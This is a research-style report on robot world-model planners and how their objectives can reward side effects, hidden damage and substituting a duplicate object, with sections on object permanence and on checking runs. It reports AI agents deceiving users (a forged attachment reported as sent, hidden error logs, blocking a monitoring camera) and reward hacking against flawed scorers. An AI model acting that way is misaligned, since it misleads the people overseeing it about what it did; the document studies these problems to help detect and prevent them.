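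In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early survey of how AI systems might cause accidents, Amodei, Olah and colleagues argued that an objective covering one part of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the rest. They added that an agent with such an objective might badly disrupt its surroundings for even a tiny advantage on its task. So when a careful method and a damaging one would otherwise score equally, a small gain in speed can favor the damaging one.

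### Pressure

In one example, a robot has to move a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. *Parenting* (2019) includes a grid world built on the same idea. The agent has to get past a movable box, and the fastest route pushes the box into a corner, where it stays for good. If the reward depends only on speed, the agent will take that route.

The final-image objective doesn't penalize time, but a limit on plan length can create the same problem. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) reports plan lengths of 5 to 25 steps, depending on the task. Suppose the plan has ten steps and a vase stands just outside the picture. Moving the mug to the shelf takes twelve steps going around the vase and nine going straight through it. At step ten, only the direct route has the mug on the shelf, so it scores better. With fifteen steps, both routes would finish and score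 the same, so the objective would no longer favor hitting the vase, but it still wouldn't favor avoiding it.

A time limit can also reduce harm. Breaking a mug and fetching another takes much longer than carrying the original to the shelf, so run D becomes less likely unless the mug is already broken.

### Incentive, once the mug has broken

Suppose the robot drops the mug on the table. A piece breaks off one side, but the rest still stands upright. The goal image shows a clear table and a blue mug on the shelf.

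The calculations below apply the 256-patch formula from Mylonas and Spyropoulos to illustrative inputs. The mug fills four patches and the loose piece fills two, and each patch where something is missing or out of place differs from the goal by 2.0. A visible glue line changes two patches by 0.5 each, and a slightly altered outline changes one patch by 0.1.

| What the robot does next | What still differs from the goal image | Cost |
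|---|---|---|
| Leaves the pieces on the table | Ten patches | 0.078 |
| Stops and calls for help | The same ten patches | 0.078 |
| Glues the mug and shelves it | The glue line | 0.0039 |
| Bins the loose piece and shelves the mug with the hole to the wall | The outline | 0.0004 |
| Bins everything and shelves a duplicate | Nothing | 0 |

Calling for help scores no better than leaving the pieces, because a phone message or a spoken warning changes nothing in the picture. It could score worse if the robot signals with a flashing light or the owner stands in front of the shelf. Help could improve the score if the owner put everything right before the plan's last step, but the world model would have to predict that, and a model trained on recordings of a robot working alone has no basis for predicting it. Even throwing the whole mug away and leaving the shelf empty incurs a penalty of only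 0.031, less than half the penalty for asking for help.

Someone who loved that mug would probably rank the options in nearly the opposite order. The objective also ranks the honest repair below both options that hide the damage, because a glue line is visible.

Rewarding the robot for calling for help doesn't solve the problem. Substituting a duplicate scores exactly the same as a careful run, so any reward large enough to make calling for help score higher than substitution also makes it score higher than doing the job properly. If the robot could collect the reward only after a breakage, it would gain by breaking mugs. The designer has to make substitution score lower instead, which requires some way of telling the duplicate from the original.

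The incentive can exist even before anything breaks. If the original mug has picked up a tea stain since the owner photographed it, a new mug matches the picture better than the original does.

The planner selects the duplicate because the predicted picture looks right, and this requires no intent to deceive. It would have selected the original for the same reason, and the fake diamond in ARC's vault would pass for that reason too.

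### The robot that covers its messes

Amodei and colleagues described this incentive with a fictional robot that cleans an office. If the robot is rewarded for not seeing any messes, it might disable its own vision or cover the messes with something it can't see through. In *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, Olah (2016) called such problems minor at the time but important for future systems.

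A goal image is harder to satisfy than a rule against visible messes. A sheet over a coffee stain would not match the photograph, and neither would the black image from a covered lens. The best cover is something already in the picture, such as a rug. Amodei and colleagues, who also mention a mess under the rug, suggest that hiding it would no longer benefit the robot if its real reward came from rare but thorough evaluations, with easier-to-collect signals used only to estimate that reward.

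The same incentive appears in software. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on everyday computer tasks that included obstacles or conflicting demands. In one task, the agent had to forward an email with a return label, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user so. Another created a text file with the original's filename, sent it, and reported that it had sent the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion.

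How often the agents misled users varied widely between models. Among runs that received a clear verdict, an AI judge found deception in 24.8% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's, 1.7% of GPT-6 Astra's and none of Claude Opus 5's 472. These figures cover all misleading reports, including forged replacements, but most were plain false statements. The differences show that a score that favors a cover-up doesn't by itself determine what a language model will do. A goal-image planner has less freedom because it carries out the best-scoring plan it finds.

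*Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) offers two explanations for why language-model agents cover up failures. Their training emphasizes answers that look helpful and complete, and a failed tool often produces only a short message with no strong penalty. An agent may then supply the missing result as if the tool had worked, even without an explicit objective to deceive.

### Which cover-ups a planner can find

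The incentive matters only if the robot can act on it. The plan has to be long enough to include the cover-up, the world model has to predict the outcome, the search has to find that plan, and the robot's hand has to be able to carry it out. To shelve a duplicate mug, for example, the robot has to clear away the pieces, open the right cupboard, take out the right mug and close the door.

Many current planners fall far short of this. Assran and colleagues found that planning one action ahead was enough for V-JEPA 2-AC because their tasks were "relatively greedy", meaning that the robot could mostly succeed by taking whatever step brought it closer to the current goal. *Touch-JEPA* (2026) also plans one step at a time toward a series of intermediate images. Opening a cupboard doesn't make the picture look more like the goal, so the cost would not lead a planner like this to open one. It may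 find none of the repairs or cover-ups listed in the table, but it could still find a cruder cover-up, since pushing the loose piece off the tabletop and out of view would cut the cost from 0.078 to 0.063.

However, planners are becoming able to plan further ahead. *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) stacks several world models that predict over increasingly long periods. The top one plans toward the goal, and its predictions become intermediate goals for the one below. In a maze with a simulated four-legged robot, using three levels raised success from 18% to 73% and reduced the computation used for planning. The top level still minimizes the distance between its last predicted state and the goal, so planning further ahead makes more cover-ups possible without adding any penalty for them. The successes were all in simulation. On recordings of real robots, the researchers tested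 only how well the plans matched what had happened.

Some safety researchers make agents short-sighted on purpose. In *MONA* (2025), Farquhar, Varma and colleagues train an agent on only the reward for its next step and an overseer's judgment of how useful that step will be later. They prove that, when choosing an action, such an agent has no incentive to influence any later state or reward. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) illustrates this in a grid world where an agent can block the camera that monitors it and then score twice. The agent did so in 91.5% of cases under ordinary reinforcement learning and in none under short-sighted training with a perfect overseer.

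Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that this protection doesn't stop misbehavior that takes a single step, and turning a mug while setting it down may take only one. For a goal-image planner, a short plan also restores the incentive to go straight through the vase.

### Evaluators who see only part of a run

Many AI systems learn from people's judgments instead of a fixed distance. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of runs, and training favors behavior like that in the runs they preferred. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyzes what happens when those people see only part of each run.

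Let V be the true value of a run and A its apparent value, meaning the value that the evaluator expects after seeing the available part. The evaluator overestimates the run by max(0, A − V) and underestimates it by max(0, V − A). Averaged over all of an agent's runs,

overestimation − underestimation = A − V

Training on these judgments maximizes A. Suppose the trained agent has a lower average V than the best possible agent but a higher average A. Then A − V is larger for the trained agent, so by the equation, people must overestimate it more, underestimate it less, or both. Lang and colleagues call the first outcome deceptive inflation. They call the second overjustification, because the agent has given up real value to make a good impression.

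Both can happen with the mug. Suppose delivering the original is worth 10 to the owner, a secret replacement is worth −10, and a broken mug with a call for help is worth −2. The owner sees a tidy shelf and is 95% sure the mug is the original. The apparent value is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so training favors the replacement over the call. Training favors the call only if the owner's confidence falls below 40%. But at 30%, a tidy shelf has an apparent value of −4 even when the robot delivered the original. A careful robot would then score better by bringing the mug to the owner for inspection every time, which wastes some of the owner's time.

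Lang and colleagues tested a software version in which an agent installs drivers and can keep error messages out of the log. Whether training taught the agent to hide the errors depended on how suspicious a simulated evaluator was of an empty log, and the behavior switched at exactly the level of suspicion the theory predicted. In another of their examples, an agent that starts in a bad state through bad luck may give up real value to hide how it started. A robot that finds the mug already cracked would have a similar reason to turn the crack to the wall.

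If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, average apparent value would equal average true value, and the problem would disappear. Lang and colleagues consider that unrealistic. Their theorem also assumes unlimited comparisons and evaluators whose choices follow a fixed mathematical rule. It describes what training pushes toward, but not how far a particular system will go. It doesn't apply directly to DINO-WM or V-JEPA 2-AC, which don't learn from human judgments, but it would apply to a robot trained on its owner's opinion of the final photograph.

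### Training against a flawed visual score

The best experimental evidence on robots comes from *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), in which a robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet whose upper drawer was already partly open. The researchers trained the robot's controller with Robometer, a model that estimates the probability of success from the instruction and eight images of the attempt. They counted an attempt as a wrong-object failure if the robot pulled the upper drawer more than 2 cm further open and failed to open the middle one.

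Before this training, the controller succeeded in 17.2% of simulated attempts and had wrong-object failures in 14.1%. Training raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points and the wrong-object failure rate by 10.9. For comparison, the researchers trained the same controller on the simulator's own measurement of the middle drawer. They also ran the controllers on a real robot arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of the table.

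| Score used in training | Simulation: change in success (points) | Simulation: change in wrong-object failures (points) | Real robot: success | Real robot: wrong-object failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (initial controller) | – | – | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 | +10.9 | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| Simulator's measurement | +13.9 | +1.6 | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer on re-rendered images | +14.1 | +1.9 | 18.3% | 10.8% |

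The small rise with the simulator's measurement is within the margin of error. On the real robot, the 14.2-point gap between Robometer and the simulator's measurement has a 95% interval of about 4 to 25 points, so the direction of the gap is clear but its size is uncertain. A second scoring model, RoboReward-8B, gave a similar result in simulation, where success rose by 5.9 points and wrong-object failures rose by 11.6 points.

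A developer could easily have missed this, because the success rate rose and Robometer looked accurate. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial controller, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. But most of those failures were attempts that achieved little, which are easy to recognize. When the failure involved the wrong object, Robometer scored the success higher only 54% of the time. When Luo and colleagues changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", it still gave higher scores to attempts that had opened the middle one. When they changed it to "pick up the cup", all the scores fell sharply. So Robometer could recognize the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction meant.

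Robometer's published training recipe penalizes each step and stops counting once the model detects success. In one set of attempts, the model detected success in 89% of wrong-object failures, at step 236 of 300 on average, and in 73% of actual successes, at step 295. These earlier and more frequent detections appear to favor the wrong drawer, but the flawed score seems to explain most of the effect of training. Wrong-object failures rose by 11.1 points with this recipe and by about as much without the step penalty.

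### Which failures grow

Luo and colleagues explain the result with a standard formula for training that improves a score without moving too far from the initial behavior. If p₀ is the initial probability of a run and r is its score, the best new probability is

p(run) ∝ p₀(run) · e^(r/β)

where a smaller β means stronger training. When training is weak, an outcome becomes more common exactly when its average score is higher than the average of the runs it competes with. On the drawer task, every run competed with every other. Successes averaged 0.64, wrong-object failures 0.61 and all runs together 0.32, so both outcomes grew at the expense of low-scoring failures. Wrong-object failures didn't have to score higher than successes.

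The researchers then used the rule to make predictions before training. In a second task, the robot had to put a bright red cube on a wooden block, with a decoy cube nearby. The initial controller mostly chose a cube by its position, so stacks of the wrong cube competed with stacks of the right one. Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. The rule predicted that errors would grow in only one of three arrangements, where a nearly red decoy stood in the favored position. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and fell from 18% to zero in the other two. The rule predicted correctly in all nine main studies, and in seven of them the researchers made the prediction before training.

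Anyone who looks at the images can see all of these failures, such as the wrong drawer being open or the wrong cube being on the block. CRITICHACK therefore shows how training enlarges a scorer's blind spot, but it doesn't show a robot concealing anything. Training could enlarge other errors of models that judge robot videos in much the same way.

The formula still suggests what would happen with damage that doesn't affect the score. Suppose 20% of a robot's initial runs are careful successes, 10% crack the mug out of view, and 70% fail in some obvious way. If the careful and cracked runs get the same scores, training multiplies both shares by the same factor. As the obvious failures disappear, the shares approach 67% and 33%. Their ratio stays the same, but the robot now cracks more than three times as many mugs. Training can thus increase the total damage even when the score doesn't favor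 it. Nobody has tested this prediction with hidden damage, and Luo and colleagues note that full training also creates new behavior that the formula doesn't cover.

### Putting the other objects back

Luo and colleagues also found a repair that needs no labeled examples. After each simulated attempt, the software returns every object that the instruction doesn't name to its starting position and redraws the images. Robometer then scores the new images. If an attempt opened only the upper drawer, they show the middle drawer closed and the upper drawer back in its starting position, so the attempt gets a low score. As the drawer table shows, training on these images raised success about as much as training on the simulator's own measurement did, and it removed nearly all the growth in wrong-object failures. In the stacking arrangement where errors had grown, wrong-cube stacks fell to zero and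 success rose from 19% to 82%.

Redrawing the images without moving anything back didn't help, so the reset itself made the difference. A stricter rule, which gave no reward if any other object had moved more than 1 mm, failed badly on the drawers. Of the initial controller's 88 successes, 85 had moved another drawer more than 1 mm, and training on the rule cut successes to 25 in 512 attempts.

In a simulator, the reset would probably also catch run D. The duplicate isn't the mug named in the instruction, so the software would return it to the cupboard and Robometer's input would show an empty shelf. This works because a simulator keeps a separate record for each mug, however alike they look. The reset wouldn't catch the mug with its hole to the wall, because that is the named mug and it stays where the robot put it. There is no such record in a real kitchen, so this kind of training has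 to happen in simulation, although on the drawer task the benefit did carry over to the real robot.

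## Whether world models keep track of what is out of sight

Suppose a glass vase stands behind a cardboard box on the shelf, and the quickest way to make room for the mug is to push the box back. A planner has a reason to avoid this only if its world model predicts that the vase is still there and that the box will hit it. If the model drops the vase from its predictions once the box hides it, the planner will rate pushing the box as safe as leaving it alone, even if its objective penalizes predicted damage. Similarly, a planner can distinguish a careful delivery from run D, in which a duplicate replaces the broken mug, only if its model predicts which mug ends up on the shelf.

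### Permanence, tracking and identity

Object permanence is the expectation that an object still exists while out of sight. Psychologists test it in infants by staging impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and watching where the infants look. Infants show signs of it from about 3.5 months, according to studies cited in *Training Object Permanence in World Models* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026).

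A model can follow a mug across an open table by tracking alone, because each new image shows the mug close to where the last one did. Once the mug goes behind something, the model needs object permanence. Keeping track of which of two identical mugs is which is a further ability. If both go behind a screen and come out again, a model may correctly expect two mugs without representing which one is the grandmother's.

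### A test with a hidden ball

Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Tracking Is Not Permanence*, tested the first version of this ability in V-JEPA 2, the video model on which the robot planner V-JEPA 2-AC is built. V-JEPA 2 has an encoder and a predictor, which fills in the embeddings of regions that the encoder did not receive. The test has three steps:

1. Software draws two versions of a short clip in which a ball moves past a patterned background. At a set moment the ball either continues or vanishes. The versions are identical until then, and afterward they differ only in the strip along which the ball moves.
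2. From that moment on, the encoder receives everything except the strip, and the predictor fills in the strip's embeddings.
3. The encoder also processes both complete versions, and the researchers check which of the two the prediction is closer to.

If ẑ is the prediction for the place where the ball should be, and z₁ and z₀ are the encoder's embeddings of that place with and without the ball, the comparison is

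e = ( ‖ẑ − z₀‖ − ‖ẑ − z₁‖ ) / ‖z₁ − z₀‖

where ‖ ‖ adds up absolute differences. A positive e means that the prediction is closer to the version with the ball.

50% isn't the right baseline for a model with no memory, because a predictor that filled the strip with background would always be closer to the empty version. Xie and Alanwar therefore repeated the test without ever drawing a ball. They also tested a box closing over a ball, using as controls a box that never held a ball and a ball that leaves the picture just as the box closes. Without the second control, a model that merely expected a ball somewhere in the scene could appear to remember what was in the box.

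The table shows the percentage of 60 scenes in which the output of the middle-sized of three V-JEPA 2 models was closer to the version with the ball. For the boxes, the time is measured from closing to opening.

| Seconds hidden | 0 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 1.07 | 2.93 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving ball | 92 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 0 |
| Same test, no ball ever drawn | 30 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Stationary ball | 100 | 83 | 63 | 52 | 25 |
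| Same test, no ball ever drawn | 67 | 23 | 7 | 0 | 2 |
| Ball in a moving box | – | – | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Ball in a stationary box | – | – | 5 | 3 | 8 |

All three models lost the moving ball from their predictions within about 0.3 seconds. From half a second on, they correctly placed a stationary ball in only 13% to 41% of scenes on average, whereas copying the last visible embedding would have scored 97% or 98%. The middle-sized model almost never kept a ball in its prediction when the ball was in a closed box.

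These results depend on how much of the picture is visible to the predictor. During V-JEPA 2's original training, about 90% of each clip was hidden. When Xie and Alanwar hid that much, the middle-sized model kept track of the moving ball for 1.1 seconds, though the other two still lost it within 0.3 seconds. They suggest that when most of the picture is visible, the predictor fills a gap using what surrounds it at that moment rather than earlier frames. A further test fits this explanation: when the ball reappeared at the end of the clip, the prediction changed only in the time step just before it reappeared. A robot's camera usually captures most of the scene, so the main test is probably closer to what a planner would face.

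### What the encoder retains

The encoder does much better. A simple classifier trained on its embeddings detected a visible ball with 100% accuracy. For 3.5 seconds after a box closed over the ball, the classifier could still tell from the box's embedding whether the ball was inside, with 91% to 100% accuracy. But the encoder processes the whole clip at once, including the frames from before the box closed, so the result doesn't show that the information would last once those frames dropped out of the clip.

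The encoder's classifier, applied to the predictor's output, detected the ball in the box in 2% of scenes after half a second and in none after that. A classifier trained on the predictor's own output could tell scenes with a ball from the controls almost perfectly, so some trace of the ball remains. But the trace is too weak to bring the prediction closer to the version with the ball, so it would be of little use to a planner that compares embeddings by distance.

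The encoder can also fail when an object is hidden realistically. In videos of real hands with a digitally added coin, the classifier detected the coin with 75% to 89% accuracy on an open palm, but with only 56% to 59% accuracy once the hand had closed. Guessing would give 50%.

### What 3,000 training steps change

Xie and Alanwar then trained the predictor, but not the encoder, for 3,000 steps on drawn scenes in which a ball enters a box that later opens. For a moving box, the predictor went from placing the ball in the box in 5% of scenes or fewer to doing so in 100%, while both controls stayed at zero. The same software produced the training and test scenes, which makes a perfect score less impressive, but the predictor still scored 85% to 97% over backgrounds from real video.

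Training seems to have taught the predictors to assume that things stay where they were, more than to keep track of them. When later frames showed that the ball's path was empty, the trained predictor still placed a ball in the hidden stretch in at least 65% of scenes for the first 1.6 seconds. Similarly, a predictor trained on clips of real hands predicted a coin in the reopened hand in 75% of cases where the coin was there, and in every case where somebody had taken it away before the hand closed. A household robot that made this error would still predict that a mug was in the cupboard after watching somebody carry it off.

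Training the encoder as well, with examples of removed coins, corrected this. The model then predicted a coin in every held-out clip where the hand held one and in no others. These clips covered only eight hand movements, and only three of those had a version with the coin removed.

Predicting embeddings also doesn't make V-JEPA 2's weakness inevitable. After 16,000 more training steps on ordinary video, with the kind of masking V-JEPA 2 already used, the smallest model kept track of a hidden moving ball for 1.1 to 1.6 seconds, though it was still poor at keeping track of a stationary one. Other models can have the weakness too. NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict1-4B, which predicts video piece by piece, kept track of a ball in a stationary box for more than two seconds, but not of one in a moving box.

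### Why the benchmark scores did not follow

IntPhys-2019 is a standard test of whether video models have learned basic physics. It pairs a possible video with an impossible one, and a model gets the pair right if its prediction error is larger for the impossible video. The container training raised the middle-sized model's score from 84.2% to 93.3%, which looks like evidence that the model had learned object permanence.

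To check, Xie and Alanwar trained other copies on the same style of scene without teaching them about the contents of boxes. They scored all the models in two ways, once with two frames of context and once by taking the smallest prediction error over several context lengths.

| Training scenes | Ball kept in a closed box | IntPhys, two frames | IntPhys, smallest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17% at most | 84.2% | 70.0% |
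| Boxes that close and open | 100% | 93.3% | 91.4% |
| Moving objects, contents of boxes not trained | 30% at most | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| Nothing moves | 30% at most | 93.8% | 90.6% |
| Objects jump at random in every frame | 30% at most | 88.7% | 91.0% |

Three of these models could not keep a ball in a box, yet they gained roughly as much as the one that could. Under the two-frame rule, about half the gain came from familiarity with drawn scenes, since even the model trained on randomly jumping objects improved by 4.5 points. That model may have lagged behind the others because its training made jumps unsurprising. Under the other rule, it did as well as the model trained on scenes where nothing moved. The models trained on removed coins, which handled the closed hand best, scored only 27% and 31% under the two-frame rule. A developer choosing a world model by its IntPhys score would therefore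 learn little about whether it keeps track of hidden objects.

### What this says about robot planners

Xie and Alanwar did not test V-JEPA 2-AC. It uses the same encoder but a different predictor, and someone would have to run the hidden-ball test on it to find out whether training on robot video taught that predictor to keep hidden objects. The main results also come from simple drawn scenes, without a robot or anything that breaks. Still, the results show that a widely used video model can fail at object permanence even when its encoder has the information, which is a good reason to test a planner's predictor directly.

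### Video generators trained on hidden objects

Zhang and colleagues trained object permanence on a much larger scale, in a model that generates video instead of embeddings. They built 150 kinds of animated scene in which objects pass behind screens, sit in moving containers, hit barriers or fall, and rendered 10,000 examples of each. They then trained PWM-WROP, a 16-billion-parameter model, to continue each clip from its midpoint, just before the key event.

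Twenty people compared PWM-WROP's continuations with those of 13 other models, without knowing which model made each one. PWM-WROP came third overall and first among the four models that continue a clip from where it stops. Its lead over the second-best of those four corresponds to winning about 78% of direct comparisons. It ranked first on scenes where a screen passes in front of stationary objects and third on scenes with containers.

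One scene also tests whether a model keeps track of which identical object is which. Three identical cups stand on a turntable with a ball under the front one, and the turntable makes half a turn. PWM-WROP lifted the cup that was now at the back, where the ball was. Seedance 2.5, a commercial model, animated the turn correctly but lifted the cup that had arrived at the front.

The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the training. The models differ in architecture, as Zhang and colleagues point out, and the comparison leaves out Cosmos3-Nano, the model they started from. PWM-WROP was also the only model trained on these kinds of scenes, and the human judges considered natural motion and agreement with the text as well as permanence. Still, the ranking and the container experiment together suggest that permanence can be trained, at least for scenes like those in the training data.

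### Following one of several lookalikes

In early 2026, most general-purpose models could not follow one cup as it was shuffled among identical cups. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) reports that every vision-language model it tested performed close to random guessing. Some described the shuffle only vaguely, and Gemini 3 Pro listed the moves one by one but included swaps that had not happened.

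Robots did better when their designers stored the relevant past for them. In *Non-Markovian Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Keyframe Chaining*, Chen, Tan and colleagues (2026) lined up three identical red cubes and had a second robot arm swap two of them. The robot then had to pick up the cube that started in the middle. The swap leaves that cube in place a third of the time, so always picking the middle cube after the swap would succeed in about 33% of trials.

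Their system includes a small network that recognizes key moments, such as a cube being set down, and saves those images for the controller. The full system succeeded in every simulated trial, while the same controller without past images succeeded in 28%. With three past images taken at fixed intervals, the controller succeeded in 4% to 84% of trials, depending on the interval, because a poorly chosen interval misses the swap. On a real robot, the full system succeeded in 55% of 20 trials, against 15% for the controller alone. The researchers had labeled the key moments for each task in training, so the network might not save the right images in an unfamiliar kitchen.

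*OCC4M* (Jedlicki, Dieudonné and Yang, 2026) stores a list of objects instead of images. Each entry records where an object is, when it first appeared and how it has moved. The system matches a new sighting to the entry of the same type with the closest expected position, if that position is within 12 cm. If an object disappears under a nearby cover, the system links the two, and the object's recorded position then moves with the cover. A language model reads the list and chooses what to pick up.

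In one task, red and green cubes all turn blue, and the robot has to sort them by their earlier color. OCC4M identified every cube correctly in all 50 trials and finished sorting in 62% of them. All the failures occurred during execution. A newer language model that received the complete series of images instead of the list never succeeded, though often because it returned an incomplete plan. The cubes stay in place while they change color, so remembering their positions is enough to sort them. The task therefore doesn't show that OCC4M could recognize a cube that had both moved and changed color out of sight.

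Shuffling cups is a harder test of whether a model tracks an object's identity. In 20 trials with three cups on a real table, OCC4M chose the cup covering the red cube 85% of the time. The language model given raw images was right 25% to 30% of the time, no better than guessing.

A list like this nearly records numerical identity, because each entry follows one object along a continuous path. In run D, the list would contain one mug last seen on the table and another that came from the cupboard, if the camera saw both. But if the robot put the duplicate within 12 cm of the original's listed position while both mugs were out of view, the tracker would treat them as one mug.

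### GPT-6 Astra on RoboMME

The strongest results come from GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose OpenAI model, on RoboMME, a benchmark of 16 simulated tabletop tasks that require memory. In two tasks, containers cover colored cubes and then change places, and the robot has to lift the container hiding the cube of a given color. Earlier in 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in 18% and 12% of trials on these two tasks.

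Jedlicki, Sethi and Yang (2026), in *Can a Frontier VLM Serve as a Robot Policy for Memory-Dependent Manipulation?*, had GPT-6 Astra direct the arm's movements with the whole episode in its context and no training on the benchmark. Jiang, Tong and Bing (2026), in *LogLook*, gave the same model a log of every action, all its earlier notes and the images it requested. Chen, Fang and Liu (2026), in *Can Astra Solve RoboMME without Breaking the Bank?*, used the model only to choose each subtask and resent the stored history with every request.

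| Who or what chose the actions | How it had access to the past | All 16 tasks | The two swap tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Their own memory | 90.5% | 92%, 90% |
| GPT-6 Astra, whole episode in context | Images and its own earlier answers | 92.1% | 96%, 98% |
| GPT-6 Astra with LogLook | Action log, notes and chosen images | 93.5% | 94%, 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra choosing subtasks | Selected images and a progress record | 79.1% | 100%, 84% |

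The people chose from ready-made skills, and a planner with access to the simulator's data carried them out, so the people's scores aren't strictly comparable. The lower overall score in the last row comes largely from two other tasks, timing a button press and inserting a peg.

All three systems supply the past explicitly, as do Keyframe Chaining and OCC4M. PWM-WROP and the retrained V-JEPA 2 have no added store of past observations and rely on the frames in their current clip. Success can depend on what the store leaves out. In a version where GPT-6 Astra only selected skills, it received one image every 1.5 seconds and succeeded in 78% and 64% of the swap trials. With ten times as many images, it succeeded in all of them. A memory that the model rewrites at every step can also lose information. Jiang and colleagues found three episodes out of 256 in which such notes lost a fact, such as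 which container covered which cube, and the robot had to guess.

It is unclear which records GPT-6 Astra depends on, because in the version with the whole episode in context, the researchers did not separate the effects of past images, the model's own descriptions and the record of its actions.

### Predicting hidden objects as well as remembering them

A planner that remembers where the vase stood must still predict what will happen if the robot pushes the box. The system in *SCOUT* (Raj and Xiao, 2026) first uses a few depth-camera images to estimate what objects are on a cluttered shelf, including ones it can't see. It describes each object with seven numbers: three for its position, three for its size and one for the probability that it exists. A world model then predicts how each object would move if the robot pushed or pulled something, and a search compares the outcomes two actions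 ahead. On tasks that involved uncovering or placing objects, SCOUT succeeded more often than the existing systems that Raj and Xiao adapted for comparison.

The search also lowers a plan's score if the world model predicts a physically impossible movement, which might steer the search away from pushing the box into the vase. But the model changes only the objects' positions, leaving their sizes and probabilities of existing the same whatever the robot does. It can therefore represent a vase that is out of sight, but it can't represent that the vase has broken.

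## Checking the whole run, the world behind the image, or both

A planner that can't represent a broken vase may still leave plenty of evidence that it broke one. After a run, the owner can look for evidence in three places, each of which misses different harms: a recording of the run, the room itself, and objects made to show what has happened to them, such as a parcel label that turns red after a hard knock.

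A recording is the natural way to find erased harm. The spill in run B was on the table for a while, so a camera running throughout would have filmed it. A recording can also show the robot taking a second mug from the cupboard. It is less useful for finding hidden harm, since it may show the mug hitting the shelf but not whether the mug cracked.

Inspection has the opposite strengths. It can find the crack in run C and the empty roll in run B, but it cannot reveal that somebody nearly slipped on a floor that is now dry. It exposes a substitution only if the copy differs from the original in a checkable way or if there is other evidence, such as pieces in the bin.

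| Evidence | Erased harm | Hidden harm | Substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording of the run | Yes, if a sensor picked it up | Often only the cause, such as a knock | Yes, if the swap happened in view |
| Inspection afterward | Only through leftover traces | Yes, with the right instrument | Only if the copy differs or other evidence remains |
| Seals, indicators and tags | Only the events they respond to | Some kinds, such as heat damage | Yes, if nobody can move or copy the tag |

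### Objects that carry their own history

Some labels and seals turn a passing event into a lasting change, so a careful run and a harmful one no longer end in the same state. A common type of shock label contains a small tube of liquid that turns red, and stays red, when a parcel takes a jolt above a certain strength. Many vaccine vials have a heat-sensitive square inside a printed ring. The square darkens with exposure to heat, and health workers discard the vial once the square is as dark as the ring. Some security tapes leave the word "void" behind when peeled off.

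Suppose the robot leaves a carton of milk on a warm counter for five hours and then puts it back in the fridge. By the next morning the carton is cold again and looks the same as before, but a heat-sensitive label on it would still show the five hours of warmth.

If the label faces the camera, the difference also shows in the final image. A person who knows where to look can see it, but it barely changes the planner's score, because a label covers about as much of the picture as a chip does. The robot can also improve the score by hiding the difference, since a mug with a red label matches the goal image better once the robot has turned the label to the wall or stuck on a fresh one. The owner therefore has to check labels by hand, and each label needs a serial number that the robot can't reproduce.

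Each indicator also detects only a narrow range of events. A shock label made for parcels won't react to a tap that chips thin porcelain, and a heat label won't react to a fall. A red shock label is evidence of a hard jolt, but not of damage or of who caused the jolt.

Engraved numbers, barcodes and radio tags can show which of two identical mugs is on the shelf, which a photograph of the mugs alone could not. But reading a tag only establishes where the tag is. If the robot moves a sticker from the broken mug to the duplicate, the scanner will identify the duplicate as the original. A number engraved in the base is much harder to move. A tag wouldn't reveal that the robot had refilled a blood tube, but a tamper-evident seal over the stopper would at least show that somebody had opened it.

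All of this requires someone to prepare the object before the run. That is routine for vaccines and blood samples, but few people will put shock labels on everyday objects such as mugs.

### Judges that watch the recording

A household robot could produce hours of video every day, so researchers use vision-language models to judge recordings. In *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) had GPT-4o decide whether robots had completed their tasks. In an early version of the project, now called WorldGym, GPT-4o saw only the first and last frames of each video. Its accuracy on four groups of simulated tasks was 59%, 63%, 71% and 83%.

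GPT-4o was much more accurate when it received frames from the whole video. On the group where it had scored 71%, it recognized 95% of the successes and almost never judged a failure to be a success. On videos of real robots, it recognized 81% of the successes. Quevedo and colleagues describe the earlier prompt as suboptimal, so its wording may account for part of the improvement. The test also measured task success, not harm. Still, if two frames are often too few to tell whether a robot did its job, they are probably also too few to tell whether it did the job safely.

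The judge that saw the whole video would have accepted run D, because its instructions required it to. The videos had such low resolution that the prompt told GPT-4o to "disregard specific object identities in the Task description when necessary", so if the task was to put a particular object in a basket, any object would do. This is a sensible way to score blurry video fairly, but it makes the judge useless for detecting substitutions. Some of the videos also came from a world model, and in these an object occasionally vanished or turned into another without the robot doing anything to it.

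Having the whole video doesn't help if the scoring rules ignore most of it. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on 2,831 robot videos. The models scored each full video from 1 to 5, but the rules define every score by the final state, so a robot that spills coffee, wipes it up and shelves the mug earns a 5.

The models were not very accurate even at this. The best, which Lee and colleagues trained for this task, was off by an average of 0.67 points, and GPT-5 by 0.81. GPT-5's average error ranged from 0.28 to 1.37 points across collections of robot videos. To create examples of failure for training, the researchers paired successful videos with the wrong instruction or cut them off early. Neither method produces examples of damage, so this training does little to teach a model to recognize it.

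### Events too brief to notice

*SOLE-R1* (Schroeder, Weng and colleagues, 2026) tests a judge that follows a run as it unfolds. The judge is a model trained to watch a robot through a moving window of recent frames, describe what changed at each step, and estimate progress toward the goal. Robots that started with random movements and learned only from these estimates reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 of 40 tasks. With GPT-5 as the judge, they reached that rate on 7 tasks.

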